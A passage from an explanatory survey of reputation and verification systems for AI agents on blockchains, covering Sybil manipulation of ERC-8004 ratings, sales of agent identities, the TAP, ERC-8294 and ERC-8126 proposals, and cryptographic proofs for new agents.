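| One party controls many wallets | A limit on the combined influence of wallets with the same funder |

Agreeing on tags looks like the easiest of these, because it doesn't require anyone to judge which reviewers are honest. Some developers have already made partial repairs, which help only the clients that use them. The Nuwa project's modified version of the contracts keeps ratings between 0 and 100, and a service named Helixa calculates its own score for agents on Base.

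The other changes have drawbacks. A median gives little protection when agents have so few ratings. The average rated agent on Ethereum has two ratings, so three false ones would control its median for about 17 cents in fees. Deposits require someone to settle disputes, which brings back the operator the registry was designed to do without. A limit per funder would apply the flagging method automatically, so unrelated customers of one exchange might together count as only one reviewer.

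None of the six changes deals with the sale of identities. An owner can sell an agent's token, and its ratings go with it, so a cheat can buy a good record. Singh advises clients to check whether an agent has changed hands. But a seller could instead hand over the wallet's secret key, and the registry would show no change of owner.

### Other designs

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, one of several newer proposals to supply what the registry leaves out, would combine an agent's ratings from different chains. This is needed because Xiong and colleagues found no correlation between the BNB Smart Chain and Base scores of 159 agents rated on both. TAP halves the score of an agent with one rating and gives full credit only to agents with at least 1,024. On Base, 1,024 ratings cost less than three dollars in fees, so this rule deters cheats only if the system also checks who wrote the ratings.

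*AgentValve* (2026) addresses the Sybil problem with a design for authorising payments. Like the flow-based scores in the previous section, the design keeps an attacker from gaining influence by adding identities.

ERC-8004's tags could provide the separate records for each context that AgentReputation proposes, if reviewers agreed on what the tags meant. Cairn has had one of the broader tests among the systems for rating AI agents described so far. Chard and colleagues ran simulations in which raters lied, colluded or hid their intentions, and also used Cairn to rate different kinds of agents in production. Cairn calculates its own scores, so its results don't show how well an open registry would work if every client chose its own formula.

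Two draft standards build on the missing validation registry. *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* (林, 2026) describes ERC-8294, a draft submitted in June under which several validators would check an agent's work together. A client could require that the validators belong to a certain number of independent operators. The draft lets each network decide how to select, pay and punish validators, so somebody still has to establish that the operators are independent.

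The other draft, ERC-8126, would give agents a risk score from 0 to 100. According to its text on Ethereum's website, verification providers would examine an agent's code, website and wallet, among other things. They would issue zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An agent could get this score before its first job. But checks of its code and wallet are meant to detect danger, and they give little indication of how well the agent works.

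### Proof for agents with no history

Cryptographic proof can partly replace a track record. One method runs the agent inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it ran. Another produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular output. Singh describes the second method as the strongest form of assurance and currently the most expensive, which rules it out for most one-cent purchases.

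*Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), a draft internet standard, argues for proof of this kind in payments. An agent normally identifies itself with a secret key, but this shows only that somebody holds the key, not what program is using it. Certifying the program would also show an established agent's clients when its operator had replaced the model.

Privacy is another reason to use proofs. A trading firm that rates its suppliers in a public registry shows competitors which agents it uses, how often and with what results. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* describes this as an economic risk and proposes credentials that don't reveal their holder's identity. This risk may be one reason so few paying clients leave feedback.

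A new provider with no record of its own could prove to the company seeking a code audit that it runs a model with a good record of finding security flaws. The company could then rely on the model's record. But the proof would not show that the model had found every flaw in this code, and a report of no flaws would be as hard to check as before.
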